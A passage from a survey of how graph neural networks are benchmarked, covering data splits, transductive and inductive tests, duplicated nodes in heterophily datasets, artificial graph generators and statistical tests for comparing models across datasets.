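On average, adversarial splits came closer than random splits to the results on new samples, with a mean squared difference of 0.011 against 0.030. But nearly all of that improvement comes from two of the seven tasks, and both test the same language model on text from the same collection of books. Adversarial splits were still too easy on four tasks and too hard on the other three.

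These figures show how high the scores were, not whether the models were ranked correctly. Søgaard and colleagues give one example that does concern ranking, in which they ran a part-of-speech tagger with and without a final layer that scores whole sequences of labels. On random splits, the version with the layer was more accurate, by 96.2 per cent to 95.2. On new text, the version without it was slightly but significantly better, by 93.0 to 92.7. Random splits therefore gave the wrong ranking for new text, but the example does not show that an adversarial split would have given the right one.

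One objection to adversarial splits is that the hardest test set need not resemble the data on which the models will be used. New data seldom come from a single extreme region of the old data, so testing on such a region may rank models by an ability that their users rarely need. Søgaard and colleagues themselves preferred several independent test sets and recommended adversarial splits only where those are not feasible.

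Larson and Shah's *Splytters*, a recent software library with 31 ways of dividing a dataset, is meant to make such splits easier to use. Larson and Shah tested eight adversarial methods on five text-classification datasets, using a linear classifier on top of a fixed sentence encoder. Compared with random splits, these methods lowered balanced accuracy by up to 36.1 points, while two control methods that should have made little difference changed it by at most half a point. No single method gave the hardest split on every dataset, so they advise using more than one.

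One of their results shows that a test set can be unlike the training set without being harder. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, one method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, yet sentiment accuracy did not fall. The method had mainly separated short sentences (7.2 words on average) from longer ones (15.3), and the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on both.

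Larson and Shah also compared two neural networks on scanned documents. On a random split, LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's text, layout and image, had a balanced accuracy of 94.9 per cent, and ResNet-50, which uses only the image, had 90.6. When the researchers grouped pages that looked alike and put whole groups in the test set, the scores fell to 80.0 and 66.3. LayoutLMv3 still scored higher, and its lead grew from 4.3 to 13.7 points.

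That larger gap may be partly due to how they made the split. They grouped the pages by their images, which removes familiar images from the test set but may leave familiar wording in it. Grouping the pages by their text might have hurt LayoutLMv3 more. The similarity measure used to make an adversarial split can favour one model over another.

### What a graph neural network gains from the test nodes

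Graphs have a further complication, because even with a temporal split, a transductive test gives the network access to the test nodes during training. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes the usual training objective as

$$
L(w) \;=\; \frac{1}{|V^{\text{train}}|}\sum_{v \,\in\, V^{\text{train}}} \text{loss}\big(f(w, X, E)[v],\; y_v\big)
$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $f(w,X,E)[v]$ is its prediction for node $v$. The sum includes only the training nodes, so the test labels play no part. But $X$ contains the features of every node and $E$ contains every link. Training can therefore draw on the test nodes in several ways:

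1. The network mixes in the features of any test papers near a labelled one. Training then adjusts the weights to suit neighbourhoods that include test papers.
2. The neighbourhoods are complete. A node has the same links during training as during testing. In an inductive test, a paper with ten neighbours may have only five in the training graph, so the network has to cope with fuller neighbourhoods later.
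3. The test nodes affect normalisation. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread over all the nodes being processed. Test nodes can influence these figures even when no path of links connects them to a training node.
4. Some methods also train on their own predictions for the test nodes. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) adds a term to the objective that pushes the network towards more confident predictions on unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes.

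None of this reveals a test label, so it is not the kind of leakage that duplicate nodes can cause by carrying a test node's label into the training set. In link prediction, however, the links are the answers. Akula, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs*, therefore remove the validation and test links from the graph on which their networks pass information between nodes.

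A transductive test still suits a finished graph with missing labels. Besides citation networks, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives the example of predicting disease in a fixed group of patients. The same data can sometimes support both transductive and inductive tests. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) describes a network of coauthors in which the task is to predict each researcher's main field. A transductive test uses the whole network from 2000 to 2007 and hides some of the fields. An inductive test trains on the network from 2000 to 2004 and predicts the fields in a separate network from 2005 to 2007. According to *Inductive Graph Unlearning* (2023), the inductive task is more common in commercial systems because their graphs keep changing.

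A statistical argument also supports the transductive test when the graph is finished. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) shows that if the graph is fixed and researchers pick the training nodes at random, the training and test nodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change any of the probabilities. Accuracy on the test nodes is then a fair guide to accuracy on the other unlabelled nodes. This no longer holds if researchers choose the training nodes by following links outwards from a few starting points. It would probably also fail for an archive that labelled its most cited papers first.

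### Changing the split and the setting separately

Most comparisons of random and realistic tests change several things at once. Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *GraphLand*, changed them one at a time. GraphLand is a benchmark of 14 datasets from industrial applications, such as social networks and online shops. For ten of them, the researchers had the dates they needed to set up three tests:

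- *Random*: a random half of the nodes for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, with the whole graph visible during training.
- *Temporal*: the same proportions, but with the earliest nodes for training and the latest for testing. The whole graph is still visible.
- *Temporal inductive*: the same temporal split, but the training graph contains only the training nodes. The validation and test nodes appear in later snapshots.

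Comparing results on the random and temporal splits shows the effect of splitting by time, and comparing the temporal and temporal inductive settings shows the effect of hiding the later nodes. The researchers tuned every model on the validation nodes, then trained it with ten different seeds, or five on the largest graphs.

The table gives results for two datasets. In pokec-regions, the task is to predict which of 183 regions each of 1.6 million social network members comes from, and the score is accuracy in per cent. In tolokers-2, the task is to predict which workers on a crowdsourcing platform were banned, and the score is average precision in per cent, which measures how well a model ranks the banned workers above the others. GT is a graph Transformer that, like GAT, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. LightGBM is a decision-tree method, and here it also received the mean,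 largest and smallest values of the neighbours' features. The ± figures are standard deviations over seeds.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Temporal | Temporal inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pokec-regions | GT | 50.06 ± 0.53 | 25.09 ± 0.58 | 17.22 ± 0.42 |
| | GAT | 46.72 ± 0.69 | 20.43 ± 0.55 | 13.38 ± 0.35 |
| | GraphSAGE | 40.76 ± 0.21 | 16.60 ± 0.28 | 8.04 ± 0.26 |
| | GCN | 35.08 ± 0.62 | 11.88 ± 0.31 | 6.88 ± 0.51 |
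| | LightGBM with neighbour features | 12.15 ± 0.02 | 5.54 ± 0.01 | 4.58 ± 0.02 |
| tolokers-2 | GT | 60.32 ± 1.21 | 34.15 ± 4.81 | 22.89 ± 10.40 |
| | GAT | 63.76 ± 1.30 | 38.59 ± 6.19 | 24.53 ± 9.55 |
| | GraphSAGE | 58.42 ± 0.92 | 17.05 ± 7.65 | 30.86 ± 9.48 |
| | GCN | 60.49 ± 0.86 | 46.72 ± 1.19 | 32.43 ± 8.03 |
| | LightGBM with neighbour features | 62.19 ± 0.35 | 31.81 ± 7.51 | 45.45 ± 0.82 |

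On pokec-regions, GT's accuracy falls by 25 points when the split becomes temporal and by another 8 when the later nodes are also removed from training. An engineer who relied on the random split would expect 50 per cent accuracy on new members and get 17. All five models still rank in the same order, and GT's relative lead over the GCN grows. Its accuracy is 1.4 times the GCN's on the random test and 2.5 times on the temporal inductive one.

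On tolokers-2, the leader changes with each test, from GAT to the GCN to LightGBM. GAT and LightGBM are only 1.6 points apart on the random test, which gives little basis for choosing between them. On the temporal inductive test, LightGBM leads by 13 points. The GNNs' scores vary widely between seeds on that test, but the standard error of the GCN's mean over ten runs is about 2.5 points, so seed variation alone is unlikely to explain LightGBM's lead, though it could easily explain the 1.6-point gap between the GCN and GraphSAGE.

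Part of the fall in the tolokers-2 scores comes from the smaller share of banned workers in the temporal tests, not from worse models. About 22 per cent of the workers in the random test had been banned, but fewer than 9 per cent in the temporal tests. Average precision tends to be lower when that share is smaller, even if a model separates banned workers from the rest equally well. The dataset has almost 12,000 workers, but the temporal test set contains only about 250 banned ones.

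Rankings were more stable across the ten datasets as a whole than on tolokers-2. On nine of the ten, the same model scored highest on both the random test and the temporal inductive test. Switching from a random to a temporal split left the order of the four GNNs unchanged on three datasets and swapped one adjacent pair in the ranking on each of the other seven. When the later nodes were removed from training, the order of the GNNs stayed the same on six datasets.

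Some of the swaps were between models that were practically tied. On hm-categories, a network of clothing products, the GCN led GraphSAGE by 0.04 points on the random test and trailed it by 2.7 on the temporal one.

LightGBM's results changed more than the GNNs' did. On avazu-ctr, where the task is to predict how often people click on advertisements, it fell from second of the five models to last when the later nodes were removed. It may be more sensitive because it relies on fixed summaries of each node's neighbourhood, such as the largest value among the neighbours, which tends to rise as the node gains neighbours.

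In GraphLand, then, random transductive tests greatly exaggerated how well most models would do on later nodes, but they usually identified the best of these models. The evidence for this second finding is limited because each dataset has one cut-off date, so the standard deviations do not include the uncertainty about which period the test covered.

### When the test period or the whole graph is new

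The Elliptic dataset, a network of Bitcoin transactions, shows how unusual a single test period can be. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) trained models to detect illicit transactions on 34 time steps of about two weeks each and tested them on the next 15. Illicit transactions made up 11.6 per cent of labelled transactions in the training period, but 0.3 per cent in one of the later steps, after several online black markets closed. Every model Maganti tracked over time did far worse once illicit transactions became rare. A single score for the whole test period does not show this drop, and a cut-off a few months earlier or later would have given a very different test.

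Maganti also compared transductive and inductive training on this dataset. GraphSAGE's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of illicit transactions found, was 0.294 after transductive training and 0.689 after inductive training. Access to the test nodes apparently made GraphSAGE much worse. On tolokers-2, GraphSAGE and LightGBM also scored higher without that access.

Maganti attributes the whole difference to the links between test transactions. This is doubtful because no link in the dataset joins one time step to another. Message passing therefore could not have carried information from the test period to labelled training transactions, though batch normalisation could have. The experiment also used test-period scores to decide when to stop training, so neither F1 score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data.

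In both GraphLand and the Elliptic experiment, the training and test nodes come from the same graph, but some tasks involve entirely new graphs. To test models on such tasks, *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generates families of artificial graphs in which the model has to work out which community each node belongs to. Each community has its own typical features and pattern of links, and every graph contains a selection from a shared set of communities. A model can therefore be tested on a community it learned about in other graphs, within a graph it has never seen.

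Van Langendonck and colleagues found that models ranked differently in transductive and inductive tests, and that strong transductive results poorly predicted success on new graphs. These findings seem less favourable to transductive rankings than GraphLand's, probably because the models were tested on new graphs, whereas GraphLand's later nodes join a network whose older part the model was trained on. Van Langendonck and colleagues used artificial graphs, but they report that model rankings on them correlate strongly with rankings on real data.

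Results can change just as much on real graphs. *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested neural methods that estimate how many edits it takes to turn one graph into another. The right answer is defined the same way for molecules, social networks and computer programs, so only the graphs differ. Of the 20 methods, 18 beat the best approximation algorithm on unseen graphs from the collection used in training, but none did on graphs from other collections.

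The ranking also changed. The method GEN had the best average rank for accuracy within its own collection, 3.16, but its average rank on other collections was 12.67. GMN-match improved from an average rank of 4.00 within its own collection to 2.96 on other collections, where it came first. The within-collection tests were inductive, because they held out whole graphs, and the researchers repeated them with different splits, but neither precaution could show how the methods would rank on graphs from another source.

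## How alike are the benchmark datasets, and what does their likeness hide?

The standard datasets for node classification come from very few kinds of network. Besides the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, researchers often use two co-author networks and two Amazon co-purchase networks from Shchur and colleagues. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that these seven datasets cover only three applications. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a later collection with much larger graphs, hardly widens the range. Of its five node-prediction datasets, three are citation networks and a fourth links products that customers buy together, so a paper could report results on eleven datasets that cover only three applications.

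In all eleven datasets, the node features come from text and linked nodes usually share a label. A ranking that holds across them is good evidence about homophilous networks with text features, but much weaker evidence about road networks or fraud detection.

### Source, task, structure and features

Datasets can resemble each other in several ways that do not always go together:

- *Source*: the records come from the same place, such as one website or one shop.
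- *Task*: the labels mean the same thing, such as the subject of a paper.
- *Structure*: the graphs have similar numbers of links per node, similar clustering and similar homophily.
- *Features*: the nodes carry the same kind of information, such as word counts.

Two pairs of datasets in GraphLand show how much the task alone can matter. One pair uses a network of clothing products to predict either a product's category or its price. The other uses a social network of artists to predict either who tends to post explicit art or how many views each artist gets. The graph is identical within each pair, though the node features differ slightly. Bazhenov and colleagues trained four GNNs on a random 10 per cent of the nodes. The scores below are accuracy for categories, average precision for explicit art, and the percentage of variance explained for prices and views. All standard deviations over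 seeds are below 0.8.

| Model | Clothing: category | Clothing: price | Artists: explicit art | Artists: views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.7 | 69.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| GAT | 68.0 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 53.4 |
| GT | 69.2 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 54.2 |

On the artists' network, the GCN scores 3.5 points lower than GAT on one task and 2.6 points higher on the other. A benchmark with only topic-prediction tasks could not reveal such a reversal, no matter how many graphs it included.

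Datasets with similar features can also hide the strengths of some models. GraphLand's nodes have numerical and categorical features rather than text alone. In the same experiments, LightGBM with neighbour features had the highest average score on five of the 14 datasets, though it ran out of time on three others. Bazhenov and colleagues attribute its success to decision trees handling numerical features and targets better than neural networks do.

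Likeness of structure is harder to judge because it depends on the measure. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, introduced a dataset called questions, whose links show who answered whose questions on a website. The task is to predict which users stayed active. Its homophily is 0.84, slightly above Cora's 0.81, so by this measure the two look alike. But 97 per cent of the users belong to the active class, and even random links would mostly join two active users. Platonov and colleagues therefore use *adjusted homophily*, which subtracts what chance would produce:

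$$
h_{\text{adj}} \;=\; \frac{h - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}{1 - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}
$$

Here $D_k$ is the total number of link ends at nodes of class $k$, and the sum is the homophily expected if links were independent of the labels. For the questions dataset, that sum is about 0.84 and the adjusted homophily is 0.02. A user's links therefore give almost no information about whether the user stayed active.

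### Rankings over a million artificial graphs

Since real datasets cover so few structures, Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *GraphWorld*, turned to artificial ones. Their system, developed at Google, generates graphs in very large numbers, trains a set of models on each and records how they rank. For node classification it uses a *stochastic block model*, a recipe for random graphs with clusters, and builds each dataset in three steps:

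1. It assigns every node to one of two to six clusters. The cluster also serves as the node's label.
2. It links pairs of nodes at random, with probability $p$ if they are in the same cluster and $q$ if they are not, where $p$ is never smaller than $q$. A further setting lets some nodes have many more links than others.
3. It draws a centre for each cluster and scatters the features of that cluster's nodes around it. The further apart the centres are, the more the features reveal about the labels.

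The graphs have 128 to 512 nodes and an average of 1 to 20 links per node. The ratio $r = p/q$ runs from 1 to 10, and the sizes of the clusters and the distances between their centres vary as well. If the $k$ clusters are equally large, the expected homophily is roughly

$$
h \;\approx\; \frac{p}{p + (k-1)\,q} \;=\; \frac{r}{r + k - 1}
$$

At $r = 1$ the links do not depend on the labels, and $h$ is 0.5 with two classes and 0.17 with six. At $r = 10$ with two classes, $h$ is 0.91. Because $p$ is never smaller than $q$, none of these graphs has nodes that are less likely to link to a node of their own class than to a node of another class. Low homophily here means that the links are nearly independent of the labels or that there are many classes.

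For node classification, Palowitch and colleagues compared eleven GNNs, a multilayer perceptron that used only the features, and a version of PageRank that used only the links. They trained each model on five nodes per class, tuned it on another five per class, and tested it on the rest.

They chose hyperparameters in three ways. In the first run, on a million graphs, they gave every model random settings for each graph. In the second, on 700,000 graphs, they fixed each model at the configuration that had done best on average in the first run. In the third, on 7,000 graphs, they tried 100 configurations of each model on each graph and kept the one with the best validation score.

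To summarise how a model ranked over $N$ graphs, they used the *mean reciprocal rank*:

$$
\text{MRR} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}
$$

The measure rewards first places heavily. A model that always ranks first scores 1, and one that always ranks second scores 0.5. A model that ranks first half the time and last of 13 the other half scores 0.54, more than the model that always ranks second.

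The researchers then mapped how the mean reciprocal ranks of the GCN, APPNP and a third GNN called FiLM varied with two properties of the graphs, homophily and the average number of links per node. The ranks changed sharply around a homophily of 0.5 and where nodes had few links. The standard real datasets occupied a small part of the map, mostly away from these areas of sharp change. The map's caption states that rankings "do not change" where the standard datasets lie, which is a stronger claim than the one in the text.

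If the map is right, a researcher who adds a fourth citation network to the usual three will probably get the same ranking of models, whether or not that ranking holds on other kinds of datasets.

The map's boundaries might lie somewhere else if the models were properly tuned. The map comes from the run in which each model had a single configuration for all graphs, because that allowed more graphs for the same computing time. In that run APPNP had the best average score, 74.2, and the GCN came eighth with 71.3. With 100 configurations of each model tested per graph, the GCN came first with 81.5 and APPNP fifth with 79.2.

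Both later runs also changed one generator setting at a time and held the others fixed. The fixed values were an average of 1.75 links per node and, by the formula above, a homophily of about 0.5, which is close to where the rankings switch. So graphs with both Cora's homophily and its average of about four links per node were probably rare. The map also uses unadjusted homophily, which would put the questions dataset close to Cora on that axis.

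Palowitch and colleagues also report that the number of nodes made almost no difference to the scores, and suggest that researchers could often test new architectures on small graphs. This would be cheap, since their node-classification experiments cost less than 120 dollars and needed no graphics processors. But their graphs had only 128 to 512 nodes, so the result is weak evidence about graphs with millions.

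### Can artificial graphs settle anything?

Bazhenov and colleagues object to shifting evaluation towards artificial graphs. They want researchers to test on real data as much as possible, because only that gives an unbiased estimate of how a model will perform in practice. Their objection is especially strong against this generator, because its features are random numbers scattered around a centre, nothing like the mix of categories and measurements in a company's records.

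Palowitch and colleagues anticipated part of this. They present GraphWorld as a complement to real datasets and say that their method does not depend on the particular generator. They are also cautious about extending their results on tuning to graphs with more complex features. They mainly argue that any handful of real datasets will be limited, and that artificial graphs can show when progress on them may fail to transfer.

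The two sides mostly answer different questions. Results on artificial graphs can refute the claim that model A beats model B on every kind of graph. But a bank cannot use them to estimate how likely B is to win on its own network, because nobody knows how often real networks resemble the graphs produced by a given generator setting. Van Langendonck and colleagues reported a strong correlation between rankings on artificial and real graphs, but they used a different generator and a different task.

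Varied real datasets lead to a similar conclusion without relying on a generator. Across GraphLand's 14 datasets, with a random 10 per cent of the nodes used for training, GAT had the highest average score on six, LightGBM with neighbour features on five, GT on two and the GCN on one. Some of these leads are small, such as LightGBM's 0.6 points over the GCN in predicting artists' views. But on a network of video streamers the GCN beat GAT by 2.6 points and LightGBM by 15, while on a network of city roads LightGBM beat both the GCN and GAT by about two.

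### The heterophily benchmarks

Some researchers did try to escape the homophilous datasets, and ended up with another narrow set. Early GNNs seemed suited only to graphs whose linked nodes share labels, so specialists developed new architectures for heterophily. As Platonov and colleagues found, they usually tested them on the same six datasets, which come from only three sources:

- texas, cornell and wisconsin contain web pages from university computer science departments, with the hyperlinks between them.
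- squirrel and chameleon contain Wikipedia articles and the links between them, and the task is to predict which of five bands an article's monthly traffic falls into.
- actor links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page.

The three university datasets have only 183 to 251 pages each. In texas, one class has a single page, which cannot be in both the training set and the test set. The usual test sets for texas hold a fifth of the pages, about 37, so one more correctly classified page raises accuracy by almost three percentage points.

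A worse problem, which Platonov and colleagues found, is that squirrel and chameleon contain large groups of nodes with exactly the same traffic and neighbours. One group in squirrel has 48 nodes, all with a monthly traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Traffic can be any whole number up to about 850,000, so this can hardly be a coincidence. Platonov and colleagues count 2,978 duplicates among squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 among chameleon's 2,277.

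The duplicates leak labels from the training set to the test set. When a group of duplicates is split between the two, a model can label a test node by finding a training node with the same neighbours. GraphSAGE classified 51.7 per cent of squirrel's duplicates correctly but only 34.7 per cent of its other nodes. On chameleon, the figures were 74.9 and 46.2 per cent. Averaging over the ten standard splits did not remove the leak, because those splits are random and divide groups of duplicates among the training, validation and test sets.

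Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates and ran 17 models on both versions. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the five models that ranked highest on the original squirrel dataset, and of GCN and GPR-GNN, which rose into the top three on the version without duplicates.

| Model | Designed for heterophily? | Original squirrel (rank) | Filtered squirrel (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | yes | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) |
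| ResNet+adj | no | 65.5 (2) | 38.4 (4) |
| GloGNN | yes | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) |
| FAGCN | yes | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) |
| JacobiConv | yes | 46.2 (5) | 29.7 (17) |
| GCN | no | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) |
| GPR-GNN | yes | 33.4 (13) | 39.0 (3) |

The rank correlation between the models' orders on the original and filtered datasets is about 0.22 for squirrel and 0.18 for chameleon. Duplicates in the original datasets may explain why the orders differ so much. ResNet+adj is a plain neural network whose input includes a list of each node's neighbours, the information needed to recognise a duplicate. It came second on both original datasets but fell to twelfth on the filtered chameleon.

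The leak explains only part of the reordering. On the filtered squirrel dataset, 14 of the 17 models score between 35 and 40 per cent, and their accuracy typically varies by about two points between splits, so the new order is uncertain. Filtering also removed more than half of the training nodes, which would lower scores even without a leak. But neither effect can explain why FSGNN lost 33 points while the GCN lost none, so most of the old leaders' advantage came from the duplicates.

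To replace the six datasets, Platonov and colleagues assembled five with low adjusted homophily from unrelated sources: the words of a long Wikipedia article, Amazon products, crowdsourcing workers, the question-answering site, and an artificial grid based on the game Minesweeper. Across the five datasets, standard GNNs took 13 of the 15 top-three places, and FSGNN took the other two. The researchers concluded that recent progress on heterophily had been largely illusory.

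That conclusion is less secure than the finding about duplicates. The "standard" GNNs in this comparison were modified versions of the originals, with an extra two-layer network after every round of message passing and other modern additions, whereas the specialised models ran with their authors' code. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reran three of the standard GNNs without most of the additions, accuracy on the Wikipedia text fell from 73.7 to 44.4 per cent for the GCN and from 80.9 to 51.1 per cent for GAT.

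Both would then rank below all eight specialised models on that dataset, though GraphSAGE, at 80.8, would still rank above them. On Minesweeper, six of the eight specialised models scored higher than all three stripped-down GNNs. The rerun may underrate the stripped-down GNNs, because it kept hyperparameters that suited the modified networks. The new datasets show that well-built standard GNNs can beat specialised models in their published form, but nobody in this exchange gave the specialised models the same additions.

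One idea from the specialists still helped on the new datasets. They had proposed keeping a node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours, as GraphSAGE does. When Platonov and colleagues added this to GAT, its accuracy on the Wikipedia text rose from 80.9 to 88.8 per cent, the best result of any model there.

The original datasets remain in use. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (September 2026) acknowledge the duplicates but report results on the original squirrel and chameleon in their main table and on the filtered versions in an appendix. The choice of version reverses some comparisons. On the original squirrel, ACM-GCN, a network designed for heterophily, scores 54.1 per cent and a simple linear method scores 41.7. On the filtered version, ACM-GCN scores 35.9 and the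 linear method 40.4.

Banihashem and colleagues kept the original data because it is standard, but they didn't need it to reuse published scores, since they ran every competing method themselves. Keeping it did not favor their own method, which loses to ACM-GCN and one other network on the original squirrel dataset but beats every competitor on the filtered version.

### Does the graph matter to the answer?

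A graph dataset that does not really test the use of a graph is harder to spot than one with duplicates. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that many benchmark graphs are poorly chosen. Some datasets cut photographs into patches and link adjacent ones, though nobody has shown that this helps with recognising objects. In traffic datasets, researchers link two sensors if they are closer than an arbitrary cut-off distance. Even for citation networks, the criticism is that similar wording might predict a paper's subject better than citations do.

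They tested this criticism on three OGB datasets of molecules, where the task is to predict a property of each molecule, such as whether it inhibits HIV. They replaced the chemical bonds with the links of a *Cayley graph*, a fixed, regular pattern that carries no chemical information. In five of the nine comparisons (three GNNs on three datasets), the GNN did at least as well with the Cayley graph's links as with the real bonds. Each result comes from only three runs, and some standard deviations exceed seven points, so several of these five results may be noise.

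In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method called RINGS. A graph dataset holds two kinds of information, links and node features, and the method damages one at a time. The researchers removed all links, linked every pair of nodes, or replaced the links with random ones. In other versions, they replaced the features with random values or a unique marker for each node. They tuned three common GNNs on the original and every damaged version, then compared the best network for each version over 100 runs.

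To decide whether two sets of scores really differ, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$
D \;=\; \max_x \,\big|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\big|
$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of runs that score at most $x$ on each version. If the links matter to the task, the original should clearly beat every version with damaged links, and likewise for the features.

Coupette and colleagues applied this test to 13 popular datasets for classifying whole graphs. Both the links and the features were informative on only three (COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1), and neither was informative on five. The networks did better without links on Enzymes, a dataset of protein structures, and with random links on DD, another protein dataset. When one GNN beats another on such a dataset, that is weak evidence that it makes better use of graph structure.

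MolHIV appears in both studies, with apparently opposite results. The Cayley graph performed as well as the real bonds in all three comparisons, whereas RINGS found the bonds informative. The most likely reason is that a hundred runs can detect a small advantage that three would miss. The two studies also used different substitutes for the bonds.

A failed test does not prove that the information is absent, only that these three networks could not use it. Coupette and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no model and no labels. It compares how far apart two nodes are in the graph, $d_S(i,j)$, with how different their features are, $d_F(i,j)$, after dividing each by its largest value:

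$$
\gamma \;=\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\,d_S(i,j) - d_F(i,j)\,\big|
$$

A value near 0 means the links and features carry nearly the same information. Two datasets of Reddit discussions failed the first test, but their links and features both varied a good deal. The researchers suggest such data might make a good benchmark with a different task. They would keep only three of the 13 datasets as they are, find better tasks or representations for five, and retire the other five.

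The advice to retire datasets deserves some caution. COLLAB is among those datasets because its graphs and features showed little variety, even though it passed the test with trained networks. A high $\gamma$ does not by itself make a dataset good, since random features would also differ from the graph. RINGS has so far covered only the classification of whole graphs, so it has not been used to assess Cora. GraphLand's results for node-level tasks are more encouraging. Bazhenov and colleagues compared each GNN with the same network without message passing, and the GNNs did better on all 14 datasets when trained on a random 10 per cent of the nodes.

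### Baselines from graph invariants

Another way to find out what a dataset tests is to see how far a much simpler method gets. von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, built one from *graph invariants*, numbers that describe a graph's shape and do not depend on how one numbers its nodes. An example is the Wiener index, which adds up the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes:

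$$
W(G) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} d(i,j)
$$

For four nodes in a row the index is 10, and for four nodes that are all linked to each other it is 6. The researchers computed dozens of such numbers for each graph. They also included the node features, summed over the whole graph and over neighbourhoods of increasing size, with no trainable weights. They then gave XGBoost, a decision-tree method, only this list and not the graph itself.

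This baseline did surprisingly well on 26 datasets for whole-graph tasks. In three widely used collections, the TU datasets, MoleculeNet and the Long Range Graph Benchmark, it was not significantly worse than the best published method, even where that was a graph Transformer. It beat all published models by a wide margin on recent datasets about the maximum flow through a network. It was also far faster to tune, since a GNN completed at most one step of the search in the time XGBoost needed to finish it.

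"Not significantly worse" is a weaker claim than "as good". The study includes only two datasets from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, and a statistical test on so few can easily miss a real difference. The baseline also did poorly on electronic circuits and on photographs turned into grids, where every graph has the same shape, so invariants can't distinguish one from another.

Still, when the baseline ties with the best models on a dataset, a GNN's high score there is little evidence that it has learned something about structure that ready-made summaries miss. On BACE, a dataset of molecules, adding up the atom and bond features without using the graph performed as well as the full baseline. Palowitch and colleagues had seen something similar in a counting task on artificial graphs, where linear regression on a single invariant, the density of links, beat all but one GNN in two of their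 three runs.

Invariants can also directly test how alike datasets are. von Moos and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict which dataset a graph came from using only its invariants. With one dataset from each domain, it was right about 99 per cent of the time. With all 26 datasets, it was right 61 per cent of the time and confused datasets from the same domain more often than datasets from different domains, as one would expect if datasets from the same domain partly repeat each other.

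But the datasets do not completely repeat each other. The researchers also tested whether XGBoost could tell which of two molecule datasets a graph came from. They chose graphs with the same numbers of nodes and links and the same spread of links per node, so that XGBoost could not rely on size. It was right 58 per cent of the time for the most similar pair, HIV and PCBA, and 89 per cent for BACE and PCBA, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting domains instead of datasets therefore overstates how alike some datasets are.

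Such differences may not affect how models rank. Larson and Shah's short and long film reviews were about equally easy to classify, and two sets of molecules may likewise differ in shape without favouring different models. Finding out requires running the same models on both sets and comparing the rankings, as Platonov and colleagues did with the two versions of squirrel.

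## How many datasets does a general ranking need?

When a ranking is meant to hold for a whole family of datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets tested, so extra runs on each dataset do not increase it. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treats such runs only as a way to make the result on each dataset more reliable.

Suppose A's true lead over B varies between datasets with standard deviation $\tau$, and the measured lead varies between independent runs on one dataset with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $N$ independent datasets and $m$ runs on each, the standard error of the average lead is

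$$
\mathrm{SE} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N m}}
$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is 1 point, three datasets with ten runs each give a standard error of 1.17 points. A hundred runs on each lower it only to 1.16, while twelve datasets with ten runs each lower it to 0.58.

Demšar imagines model A beating model B on each of 1,000 datasets without a statistically significant difference on any of them. Luck could explain any one of these wins, but hardly all 1,000. It is a more plausible explanation for three wins, because if two models are equally good and never tie, one of them will win on all three datasets a quarter of the time. Winning on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed would therefore be weak evidence that a model is better, even if the three datasets were unrelated. Under the *sign test*, which only counts wins, one model has to win on every dataset, and there have to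 be at least six, before the probability of such a result between equally good models falls below 5 per cent.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It uses ranks because a one-point gain may mean much more on one dataset than on another. Suppose there are $k$ models and $N$ datasets. On each dataset the best model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied models share the average of their ranks. Let $R_j$ be the average rank of model $j$ over the $N$ datasets. If the models are equivalent, every $R_j$ should be close to $(k+1)/2$, and the Friedman statistic measures how far they are from it:

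$$
\chi^2_F \;=\; \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 \;-\; \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]
$$

Comparing this number with a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom gives a *p-value*, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the models were equivalent. Demšar's rule of thumb is that the chi-squared approximation works for more than ten datasets and more than five models. Exact tables exist for smaller comparisons.

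A small p-value shows that some models differ, without showing which. The Nemenyi test then compares the models in pairs, and declares two of them different if their average ranks differ by at least the *critical difference*

$$
\mathrm{CD} \;=\; q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}
$$

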